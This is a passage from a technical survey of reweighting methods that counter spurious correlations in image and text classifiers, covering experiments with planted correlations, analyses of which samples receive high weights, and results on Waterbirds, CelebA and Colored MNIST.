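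Holstege and colleagues recommend weights below the textbook ratio, and Stromberg and colleagues recommend weights above it. The results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Holstege and colleagues minimise the average loss on the target distribution, so some extra error on the rare group can be worthwhile if it makes the model more stable. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error on the worse class, which means making the two classes' errors equal even if the average error rises. Tuning for worst-group accuracy should therefore lead to larger weights than tuning for unbiased accuracy.

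### Between the two extremes

The theorems about calibration and those about fading weights assume opposite extremes. Xiong and colleagues analyse an ideal main classifier that never memorises anything and whose predictions all depend on the exact weights. Zhai and colleagues analyse classifiers that have so many parameters and train for so long that the weights no longer matter. Real training usually stops between these extremes. BERT, a language model common in this research, typically trains on a new task for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before their most heavily weighted versions settled.

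Proofs can still rule out general claims, such as that correct weights are enough for any network and any length of training. They also show which settings are worth varying, such as the auxiliary classifier's confidence, the stopping time and the penalty on large parameters. They cannot predict a particular network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. That accuracy depends on how quickly the network learns to recognize birds and backgrounds from photographs, and every proof here replaces the photographs with a few numbers or simplifying assumptions.

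## Experiments with artificially planted correlations

To see how real networks respond to a spurious attribute, researchers add one to a dataset that did not have it. They then know its value for every sample and can choose how often it matches the label. They can also train a second network on the same kind of images without the correlation, and measure the harm the correlation causes by the difference in accuracy between the two networks.

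For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random and varied the shade from image to image. Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses ten distortions of adjustable severity. It has two versions, one with effects such as snow, fog and heavy compression, and the other with mostly noise and blur.

### When a planted attribute does harm

Nam and colleagues first tested whether a strong correlation always misleads a network. They trained networks on data in which 99% of the samples were bias-aligned, then swapped the roles of label and spurious attribute. The table shows unbiased accuracy, and its last two rows are for the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

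| Label | Spurious attribute | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | Distortion | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Distortion | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The planted correlation between colour and digit severely impairs a classifier's recognition of digits but not its recognition of colours, although the correlation is equally strong in both cases. Nam and colleagues call harmful correlations malignant and harmless ones benign. They conclude that a correlation does harm only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the intended feature.

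The accuracies alone don't prove this, because the table doesn't measure ease of learning separately from harm. The training losses are more direct evidence. When colour is the spurious attribute, the network fits the bias-aligned digits first and the bias-conflicting ones later. *Learning from Failure* exploits this delay. When the roles are swapped, the loss curves for the two groups almost coincide.

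One conference reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper doubted that "malignant" and "benign" are fixed properties of an attribute, since the outcome could change with the network, the learning rate or the number of training samples. Another pointed out that an attribute can be easy to learn without being unwanted. In the swapped experiment, for example, colour is both the label and the easier attribute.

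### A marker that language models follow

An experiment by Utama and colleagues on MultiNLI sentence pairs shows the same order of learning in text. They added a digit representing a label (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neither) to the start of the second sentence in 30% of the training pairs. The digit matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these pairs, depending on the version of the experiment.

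They then tested the language model BERT at intervals during its training. They used two sets of sentence pairs, one with only correct digits and one with only wrong digits. The sets were otherwise alike, so a model that ignored the digit would do equally well on both. Early in training, accuracy was close to 100% with correct digits and close to 0% with wrong ones. Random guessing would give 33%, so accuracy near zero means the model was following the digit.

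The pattern was clearest when the digit matched the correct label 90% of the time, but it also appeared at 60%. In the 60% experiment, the digit matched the correct label in only 18% of all training pairs and a wrong one in 12%. A spurious attribute can thus dominate early training even if most samples lack it and it is often misleading. However, few attributes are as easy to learn as a digit at the start of a sentence. Word overlap, which requires comparing two sentences, might take longer to learn.

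### Accuracy after reweighting

Nam and colleagues varied the share of bias-aligned samples from 95% to 99.5% and compared standard training with *Learning from Failure* (LfF). These are their unbiased accuracies from 2020, again with the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10:

| Bias-aligned samples | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF |
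|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

A classifier that used only the colour would score 10% here, because a tenth of the test images are bias-aligned. Standard training on Corrupted CIFAR-10 scores close to this when 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned. *Learning from Failure* raises every accuracy by 8 to 28 percentage points, but its results remain well below the 96.4% and 80.0% that the networks reach when the training data lack the correlation.

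Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images alone, from which one can calculate accuracy on the bias-aligned ones. On Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, a classifier with standard training correctly labels 99.9% of the bias-aligned digits and 44.8% of the bias-conflicting ones. With *Learning from Failure*, the figures are about 72% and 74%. This closes the gap, but the main classifier now misclassifies more than a quarter of the digits in their usual colour. On new data with the same mix as the training data, its accuracy would be about 72%, compared with 99% for standard training.

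On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy on the bias-aligned images drops from 99% to about 58%. A reviewer asked whether this loss is necessary to do well on the bias-conflicting images. Part of it is unavoidable, since a classifier that no longer uses the distortion has to recognise the object. But networks trained without the correlation recognise 80% of the objects, so the main classifier has also learned less about the objects than it could have from the images. Low weights on almost all of the training data would have this effect.

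Nam and colleagues also varied how easy the planted attribute was to detect. Changing the amount of colour variation made little difference. More severe distortions reduced unbiased accuracy from 35.4% to 22.7% with standard training and from 52.1% to 41.4% with *Learning from Failure*. Severe distortions also hide the object, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an easier spurious attribute. Some figures are also inconsistent. At the mildest setting, *Learning from Failure* scores 52.1% on all test images and 43.8% on the bias-conflicting ones, which would require more than 100% on the rest.

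### How much depends on the special loss

To measure what the generalized cross-entropy loss contributes, Nam and colleagues trained the auxiliary classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else. With 99% alignment, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as standard training. On the two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2% and from 41.3% to 22.9%, two or three points above standard training.

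The training curves suggest that this happens because an ordinary network partly learns the digits' shapes. It reaches about 50% accuracy on the bias-conflicting digits, so its errors no longer identify the images in unusual colours. The auxiliary classifier trained with the generalized loss stays close to random guessing on these digits. Almost all of the gain therefore depends on keeping the auxiliary classifier from learning the digits.

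How the two classifiers are combined also matters. Nam and colleagues kept their auxiliary classifier but replaced the weights with a rule from RUBi, an earlier method that uses the auxiliary classifier's output to mask the main classifier's predictions during training. At 99.5% alignment, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 36.4%, barely above the 35.3% of standard training. They infer that reweighting generally works better than changing predictions directly, but one alternative rule tested on one dataset is weak evidence for this. *Bias In, Bias Out?* lists results for the complete RUBi method on Biased-MNIST, a similar dataset with coloured backgrounds. RUBi scores 43.0% at 99.5% alignment but 90.4% at 99.7%, where *Learning from Failure* scores 63.7%. These results are too erratic to rank either approach above the other.

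In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) argue that auxiliary classifiers tend to memorise the bias-conflicting images within a few epochs, even with the generalized loss. They therefore train a diffusion model to generate images of each class, and train the auxiliary classifier only on those. If at least 95% of a class is bias-aligned, the generated images mostly show the spurious attribute too. The auxiliary classifier then classifies the real images, whose labels it has had no chance to memorise.

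### Derived weights against heuristic ones

Do and colleagues used planted correlations to compare the derived weight, 1/*p<sub>b</sub>*, with two heuristic methods, *Learning from Failure* and PGD, and reported the accuracies below.

| Dataset and share of bias-aligned samples | Standard | LfF | PGD | 1/*p<sub>b</sub>*, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 99.5% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
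| Colored MNIST, 99% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Colored MNIST, 95% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99% | 34.6% | 53.4% | 47.4% | 51.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 70.5% |

The derived weight is always among the best two methods but does not clearly beat the heuristics. PGD is slightly better on all three versions of Colored MNIST, and *Learning from Failure* is better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99%. In the two rows where the derived weight comes first, its lead over the second-best method is smaller than the variation between runs. Do and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the other methods but left most of their other settings at the defaults, which if anything favours the derived weight.

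Do and colleagues also checked whether the settings that worked best were the ones theory predicts. They divided the average weight of the bias-conflicting samples by the sum of that average and the average weight of the bias-aligned samples. On Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, accuracy peaked when this ratio reached 0.99, the share of bias-aligned samples, a match they describe as remarkable. But they capped the weights at 100 in this experiment, and no weight can be below 1, so the ratio could not exceed 100/101, or about 0.990. The experiment could not have found a higher optimum.

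The experiment at 99.5% alignment is a better test because it included much larger caps. A cap of 200 worked best, and at that cap the measure again matched the share of bias-aligned samples. But with ten labels, independence requires a ratio of 1,791, about nine times as large. *Bias In, Bias Out?*, which uses attribute labels to determine the weights, has the same ratio. The experiment had only about 300 bias-conflicting images, so the result fits the argument of Holstege and colleagues for smaller weights when samples are scarce.

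### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Later papers still use these datasets, but not always in the same form. Do and colleagues chose more distinctive colours, applied them to the background, used milder distortions and trained different networks. At 99.5% alignment, standard training reaches 80.2% accuracy on their Colored MNIST, compared with 35.3% in the original experiments. This gap is larger than any gain from reweighting in either paper.

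*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) and *Bias In, Bias Out?* report more recent figures. The table's digit columns are for 99.5% alignment and its object columns are for 99%. The digit results in the last row are from Biased-MNIST.

| Figures from | Digits, standard | Digits, LfF | Objects, standard | Objects, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
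| Nam and colleagues | 35.3% | 63.4% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| Do and colleagues | 80.2% | 93.4% | 34.6% | 53.4% |
| Asaad and colleagues | 35.2% | 52.5% | 28.5% | 33.1% |
| *Bias In, Bias Out?* | 75.1% | 90.3% | 26.9% | 33.1% |

*Learning from Failure* beats standard training in every row, but its lead on the objects ranges from 5 to 19 points. On Colored MNIST, Asaad and colleagues list almost the same baseline as the original paper but a result for *Learning from Failure* that is 11 points lower. The two recent papers report the same accuracy for the method on Corrupted CIFAR-10, to two decimal places, at all four levels of alignment. Asaad and colleagues state that they took their figures from an earlier publication, so the matching results are not two independent replications.

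*Learning from Failure* is no longer close to the best result. Asaad and colleagues draw two batches of samples for every update, one with the original mix and one with a more even mix of attribute values. If the losses on these batches are *L<sub>b</sub>* and *L<sub>lb</sub>*, the network minimises

$$L_{ext}=L_{lb}+\beta\,(L_{lb}-L_b).$$

On average, this equals training on a single batch with a different mix. An attribute value that makes up a share α of a label's samples then has the share

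$$\alpha+c(\beta+1)\left(\frac{1}{A}-\alpha\right),$$

where *A* is the number of attribute values and *c* sets how even the second batch is. The groups are balanced when *c*(β + 1) = 1, and larger values give the rare groups more than an equal share. When attribute labels are missing, a first classifier with standard training replaces them. Within each label, the samples to which it gives the lowest probabilities count as bias-conflicting.

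On Colored MNIST at 99.5% alignment, the method reaches 77.3% accuracy without attribute labels and 77.8% with them, while balancing the true groups gives 77.7%. Networks reach 96.4% without the correlation. Since knowing the true groups adds almost nothing, most of the remaining gap probably comes from having so few digits in unusual colours to learn from. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99% alignment, the method reaches 45.6% without attribute labels and 50.8% with them, so finding the bias-conflicting images is still part of the problem there.

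### Two attributes, or no exceptions

All of these experiments plant one attribute. Multi-Color MNIST has two, because the left and right halves of the background each have a colour that usually matches the digit. *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports accuracy separately for each combination:

| Left colour | Right colour | Standard | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.2% | 4.7% |
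| Conflicting | Aligned | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The standard classifier relied mainly on the left colour. After reweighting, the main classifier relied almost entirely on the right colour, so a test that measured only reliance on the left colour would have made the method look successful. The main classifier probably switched because the auxiliary classifier had learned the left colour, which meant that the samples with large weights were those in which the left colour was misleading. In most of these samples, the right colour still matched the digit and was easier to learn than the digit's shape. Average accuracy over the four combinations fell from 58.2% to 52.0%.

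*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis et al., 2025) tested several methods on UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures in which both the background and a second object match the type of car 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 46.9% for *Learning from Failure* and 72.5% for *Just Train Twice*, although both averaged around 80% over all groups. The tests used the settings recommended in the original papers, so tuning might have improved these results. The paper observes that research has moved from planting single attributes to planting several at once, and that many existing methods struggle with several.

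*BiasEdit* (2026) includes experiments with no bias-conflicting training samples. In these experiments, earlier methods often did worse than random guessing on bias-conflicting test images, while their accuracy on bias-aligned ones remained very high. *BiasEdit* avoids this problem by detecting likely spurious attributes and editing training images to create the missing bias-conflicting samples.

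Knowing the attribute in advance can also make a method look more necessary than it is. Do and colleagues left out colour jitter, a routine technique that randomly changes the colours of training images, because it can remove a colour bias without reweighting. That was the right choice for comparing methods, but someone who already knew colour was the problem could use colour jitter instead.

Finally, planted correlations are usually much stronger than natural ones. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) compares datasets by how strong their spurious correlations are and how widespread they are. On the second measure, the standard benchmarks score 1, while COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, scores 0.08 and COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, scores 0.15. Models still learn the weaker correlations in such data. But an auxiliary classifier is less likely to favor a spurious attribute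 that is absent from most samples or often mispredicts the label, so success at 99% alignment does not guarantee that its errors will identify the right samples in these datasets.

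## Inspections of which samples receive high weights

An increase in accuracy is only indirect evidence that the auxiliary classifier flagged the right samples. Researchers can check this directly on datasets with attribute labels. They run the procedure without the labels, then use them to see which groups the heavily weighted samples came from.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues inspected the error set, the samples that *Just Train Twice* upweights, on four datasets. For each dataset, they compared the error set with the worst group, the one with the lowest test accuracy under standard training. *Recall* is the share of this group that is in the error set, and *precision* is the share of the error set that belongs to this group.

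| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The error set contains most of the worst group in every dataset, but it consists mainly of other samples. Precision is still 2 to 16 times the group's share of the training data, a ratio that Liu and colleagues call enrichment. They report it for every group, which makes it possible to reconstruct the Waterbirds error set of about 257 images:

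| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

This auxiliary classifier is mediocre at detecting bias-conflicting images in general. It misses about half of them, and nearly all of those it misses are landbirds on water. More than half of the images it flags are waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suspect that label imbalance is the cause. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained classifier will lean towards "landbird".

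The reconstruction also explains why λ = 100 worked on Waterbirds, although it would reverse the correlation if the error set were perfect. In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 1.6% of the images with land backgrounds. With the actual error set and λ = 100, their weighted shares are about 68% and 56%, so the background is only a weak predictor of the bird type. With the same error set and λ = 19, which would be the right value if the error set were perfect, the shares would be 71% and 21%.

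On CelebA, roughly 85% of the error set are blond people, most of them women, for whom the correlation holds. On CivilComments, toxic comments about each of the eight identities are about 8.5 times as frequent in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic ones are almost absent. An auxiliary classifier that almost never predicts "toxic" would produce this result, and repeating its errors would then only balance the labels. Liu and colleagues mention that balancing the labels alone gives about the same worst-group accuracy on this dataset as group distributionally robust optimisation. On MultiNLI, the figures imply that the auxiliary classifier misclassified around 30% of all training pairs, so most of its error set probably consists of pairs that are difficult for reasons other than the spurious correlation.

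### Groups matter more than individual images

Liu and colleagues then altered the Waterbirds error set to see which of its properties mattered. Replacing every flagged image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, from 86.7% to 86%. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered it by 6 points, to 80.7%. The number of images from each group therefore matters much more than which images they are.

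Part of the loss in the removal test may come from the repetition factor λ. If λ stayed at 100, landbirds would make up 87% of the weighted images with water, which would reverse the correlation on that background. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for similar tests in which they kept the original settings.

A coarser swap, which replaced the flagged bias-aligned images with random bias-aligned ones, was more harmful and lowered worst-group accuracy considerably. This agrees with the first swap test, because about three quarters of all bias-aligned images show landbirds on land, so a random draw would remove most of the waterbirds.

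Liu and colleagues also used the attribute labels to build an error set of exactly the bias-conflicting images. Worst-group accuracy was lower with this set than with the auxiliary classifier's actual errors, at 75.9% versus 86.7% on Waterbirds and 57.2% versus 81.1% on CelebA. Weights that only remove the correlation leave waterbirds with 23% of the total weight, and the actual error set happens to correct this imbalance as well. In CelebA, the bias-conflicting images also include women without blond hair, who are not rare.

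High loss alone is a less reliable signal. CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction of samples with the highest loss at each step, keeps changing which samples it emphasises. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of these samples varied between 1% and 10% during training, and recall sometimes fell to 20%. On CelebA, precision was slightly higher than for *Just Train Twice*, but recall was only 13%.

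### Bias-conflicting samples that the auxiliary classifier gets right

Low recall can mean that the auxiliary classifier has memorised some of the labels or has begun to learn the intended feature.

In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) tracked error rates on bias-conflicting training samples over 30 epochs on UrbanCars and on CelebA faces, where the label was whether the person smiles and the spurious attributes were gender and age. The error rates kept falling with both standard training and the generalized cross-entropy loss, and standard training brought them close to zero on CelebA.

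If training stops earlier, the classifier has not yet fully learned the spurious attribute, so it also misclassifies some bias-aligned samples. If 95% of the samples are bias-aligned, an error rate of 5.3% among them produces about as many misclassified samples as there are bias-conflicting ones.

Hu and colleagues therefore keep training but gradually remove the misclassified samples from the auxiliary classifier's view, a scheme they compare to an echo chamber:

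1. After each epoch, halve the weight of every sample the auxiliary classifier gets wrong.
2. Skip this step for any class whose error rate is still above a threshold (30% or 50%, depending on the dataset), since the classifier has not learned that class yet.
3. Give each sample the inverse weight in the main classifier's training, rescaled so that every class has the same total.

After five halvings, a sample has a weight of 1/32 for the auxiliary classifier and, before rescaling, 32 for the main one. The formula doesn't cap the main classifier's weights, so 20 halvings would give a weight of about a million. A mislabeled sample could reach that weight as easily as a bias-conflicting one.

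With this scheme, the auxiliary classifier's error rate on the bias-conflicting training samples stayed high. Its accuracy on new bias-conflicting images fell only from 68.5% to 65.5% on CelebA and from 49.6% to 45.3% on UrbanCars. The scheme thus mostly prevents memorisation and removes little of what the classifier has learned about smiles or cars in general.

The main classifier nevertheless improved a great deal. Its worst-group accuracy for smiles was 58.7%, compared with 38.7% for *Just Train Twice* and 35.5% for *Learning from Failure*. However, its average accuracy over the groups was 69.5%, below the 76.0% of standard training. Hu and colleagues report accuracy after the last of 100 epochs for every method, which disadvantages methods that depend on stopping at the right time.

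### Several auxiliary classifiers instead of one

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, train two auxiliary classifiers that differ only in their random starting points. They call the procedure peer-picking. For each sample, it compares the two probabilities of the recorded label with a threshold:

- If both are above it, the sample is probably bias-aligned, and both classifiers train on it.
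- If both are below it, neither classifier trains on it.
- If only one is above it, that classifier has probably memorised the sample, and a training step in the opposite direction raises its loss again.

A sample's score is 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*, averaged over both classifiers and over all epochs. The averaging removes the need to find the best moment to stop.

Zhao and colleagues measured how well different scores rank bias-conflicting samples above bias-aligned ones. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. A random ranking would get about 2% on this version of Colored MNIST and 1% on this version of CelebA.

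| Source of the score | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Early stopping | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Standard training, averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One classifier trained only on confident samples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Peer-picking, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

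Averaging contributes more than the second classifier. It raises the generalized cross-entropy score on Colored MNIST from 37.0% to 89.3%, so the information was present during training but had largely disappeared by the end.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how recall affects the main classifier. They set the cut-offs so that precision was similar for all scores and trained with weights that balance the influence of flagged and unflagged samples. On Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy was 76.6% at a recall of 23%, 86.3% at 46% and 89.5% at 85%. At a recall of 0.8% it was 49.2%, compared with 73.6% for standard training. The flagged set then contained about ten of the 1,200 bias-conflicting digits, and these had as much influence as the rest of the dataset. Reweighting with very low recall can therefore give lower accuracy than standard training, while the last improvements in recall add little.

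Detection remains harder on photographs, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. At the usual cut-off, precision is above 99% on Colored MNIST. On Waterbirds, precision is 77.7% and recall is 65.2%, and on CelebA, precision is 79.1% and recall is 50.0%.

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* that a single auxiliary classifier is also unstable. On CelebA, the share of blond men among its errors changed considerably with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points with the random starting point alone. They replaced it with a committee of 30 to 40 small classifiers, each trained on its own random subset of the data. For CelebA, each subset contains 300 images, so very few members were trained on any given image and could have memorised it. Because most subsets consist almost entirely of bias-aligned images, most members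 rely on the spurious attribute.

If *c* is the share of members that classify a sample correctly, its weight is

$$w=\frac{1}{c+0.02}.$$

A sample has a weight of 0.98 if every member classifies it correctly, 1.9 if half of them do, and 50 if none do. These weights resemble the capped inverse probability of Do and colleagues, with the vote share in place of *p<sub>b</sub>* and a cap of 50.

The committee keeps changing while the main classifier trains, because each member learns to match the main classifier's predictions on samples outside the member's own subset. Once the main classifier classifies a bias-conflicting sample correctly, more members do too, and the sample's weight falls.

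All of these classifiers use features from a network trained without class labels. On these features, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 38.5% with standard training, 64.1% with a single auxiliary classifier, 81.3% with the committee and 85.5% when the committee also learned from the main classifier. The increase from 64.1% to 81.3% reflects both the committee and the weighting formula, because the single classifier gave its errors a fixed weight of 50 instead. In a separate test that varied only the number of members, accuracy rose until the committee had about 40 members, so the committee itself helps.

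### Separation in the first epochs

An error set contains only misclassified samples. If an early classifier gives most waterbirds on water a probability of 0.99 and a waterbird on land 0.6, the waterbird on land still counts as correct and is left out of the set. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found that *Just Train Twice* and a related method, EIIL, assign many minority samples to the majority in this way. The few minority samples they do find then need very large weights, which can strengthen any other correlation among those samples.

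Yang and colleagues prove that the groups are separable early on. Their theorem concerns a wide network with two layers, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first training steps. During this phase, the contributions of the spurious and the intended feature to the output for class *c* grow in proportion to

$$\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

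Here *v<sub>s</sub>* and *v<sub>c</sub>* are the two features, *n<sub>c</sub>* is the size of class *c*, and *n<sub>c,s</sub>* and *n<sub>c′,s</sub>* are the numbers of samples with the spurious feature in class *c* and in the other class. For two equally common classes, the condition for the spurious feature to dominate has the same form as in Fazla and Hashemi's model. The background pushes the outputs for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land in opposite directions, which separates the two groups.

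SPARE clusters the model's outputs within each class after one or two epochs of training, using a standard criterion to choose the number of clusters. It then draws samples from small clusters more often, roughly in inverse proportion to cluster size. Because it clusters within classes, a rare label alone does not make a sample look bias-conflicting.

Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with the repetition scheme of *Just Train Twice* to isolate the effect of better groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.1% to 86.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. SPARE's sampling reached 91.6% with the same groups, so the sampling contributed at least as much as the groups' accuracy. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, *Just Train Twice* lost 40 points or more on cars for which both attributes were misleading, while SPARE lost 8.9.

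Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs with no planted correlation. The clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. They then labeled the backgrounds by hand and measured a minority recall of 92.8% for SPARE and 82.6% for *Just Train Twice*. The comparison favors SPARE somewhat, because it tests all methods on a correlation that SPARE had found.

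### Mislabeled, rare and merely hard samples

Better protection against memorisation does not stop a method from flagging samples that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the spurious attribute. When Zhao and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST without any correlation between digit and colour, their method flagged hard digits. Its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of standard training (96.8% versus 97.8%) and higher than that of *Learning from Failure* (95.1%).

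Wrong labels are more harmful. An auxiliary classifier that resists memorisation would keep misclassifying mislabeled samples, and they would keep their large weights.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, published in October 2026, responds by abandoning losses and errors as signals. Its method, POTER, compares the training images with a reference set of correctly labeled validation images, taken mainly or entirely from the bias-conflicting groups. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, where the cost here is the squared distance between image features from a pretrained network. The solution includes a number *f<sub>i</sub>* for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The weights are

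$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

and a smaller τ makes them more unequal. Images that resemble the reference set have a low *f<sub>i</sub>* and a large weight.

POTER compares images only with reference images that have the same label. Without this restriction, it could match waterbirds on water to the reference images of landbirds on water because of their shared background. The restriction also reduces the weight of mislabeled images. If a landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", POTER compares it with real waterbirds on land and gives it a small weight because the resemblance is weak, whereas a loss-based method would give it a large weight.

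The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when a given share of the training labels is flipped at random. AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss samples, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels using similar images.

| Flipped labels | Group DRO (true groups) | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
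| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

Label noise degrades Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) even though it is given the true groups, so noise creates difficulties beyond finding the bias-conflicting samples. KNN-RAD performs especially poorly when the noise is confined to the minority groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups flipped, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5%, compared with 78.3% for POTER. KNN-RAD cannot use similar images to correct a label when most of those images are also mislabeled.

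POTER gets this robustness from its validation set, which must have correct labels and attribute labels and must cover the relevant groups. POTER has no auxiliary classifier and directly uses the kind of annotation that *Just Train Twice* needs only for tuning. The noise experiments also do not include *Just Train Twice* or *Learning from Failure*, so the evidence against these two methods is indirect.

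### Detection signals from 2026

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for bias-conflicting samples after training, when the losses no longer distinguish them from bias-aligned ones. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted label changes. Kumar reasons that a network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule but memorises bias-conflicting ones individually, which makes its predictions on the memorised images more fragile.

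On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in both bias-conflicting groups, but only for 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar flagged the 462 images whose prediction changed, and 169 of them were bias-conflicting, a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and gave all four parts equal total weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used.

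With these weights, images with a matching background still carry about 78% of the total weight, down from 95% when the two classes have equal weight. With the same recall and no false alarms, they would carry about 49%. Low precision therefore accounts for most of the remaining correlation, which suggests that Kumar is wrong to consider false alarms fairly harmless.

Memorisation is also an uncertain explanation. The blur removes fine detail but preserves colours and coarse shapes, so water still looks like water while the bird becomes harder to recognise. Predictions could change simply because the network relies on the background instead, as in Puli and colleagues' experiments with corrupted inputs. If so, the signal would fail for spurious attributes that consist of fine detail. Kumar tested the method on one dataset, with one random seed and one blur strength, and did not compare it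 with other methods under the same conditions.

Fazla and Hashemi give each sample two scores to distinguish bias-conflicting samples from those that are merely hard. Ordinary difficulty scores combine both kinds of difficulty, and their analysis shows that the spurious attribute dominates these scores early in training. A common bird on the wrong background can therefore appear harder than an unusual bird on the right one.

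They first train an auxiliary network, giving more weight after every epoch to the samples with the lowest loss. They then train a second network and combine its outputs with those of the first, much as He and colleagues do, so that the second learns mainly what the first has not learned. They average each network's loss on a sample over all epochs to estimate how much the network has to memorise that sample. The first network's score measures the difficulty due to the background, and the second network's score measures the difficulty due to the bird.

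Fazla and Hashemi checked the separation by training another network on images of the birds alone. For the 100 images with the highest second score, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

They use the scores to select data instead of weighting it, taking samples with a high first score and filling any remaining places with bias-aligned samples chosen by the second. Standard training on a tenth of the Waterbirds training set selected this way, about 480 images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth and 88.1% for the images with the highest values of EL2N, an ordinary difficulty score. The separate scores improved on EL2N by much more on a version of Colored MNIST (83.4% against 52.7%) and on MetaShift, another photograph dataset (79.4% against 35.2%).

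## Tests on correlations found in real data

Researchers cannot set the strength of a correlation in collected data or train a second network on the same data with the correlation removed. They can only measure accuracy for each group, which requires attribute labels on the test samples. In CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the correlation was already in the photographs and texts. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because its images are composites and Sagawa and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation.

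The correlations in collected data are weaker, based on the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). In CelebA's training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier given only a person's gender would always predict "not blond". In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, but only 7% of all pairs contain such a word.

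### Worst-group accuracy on four datasets

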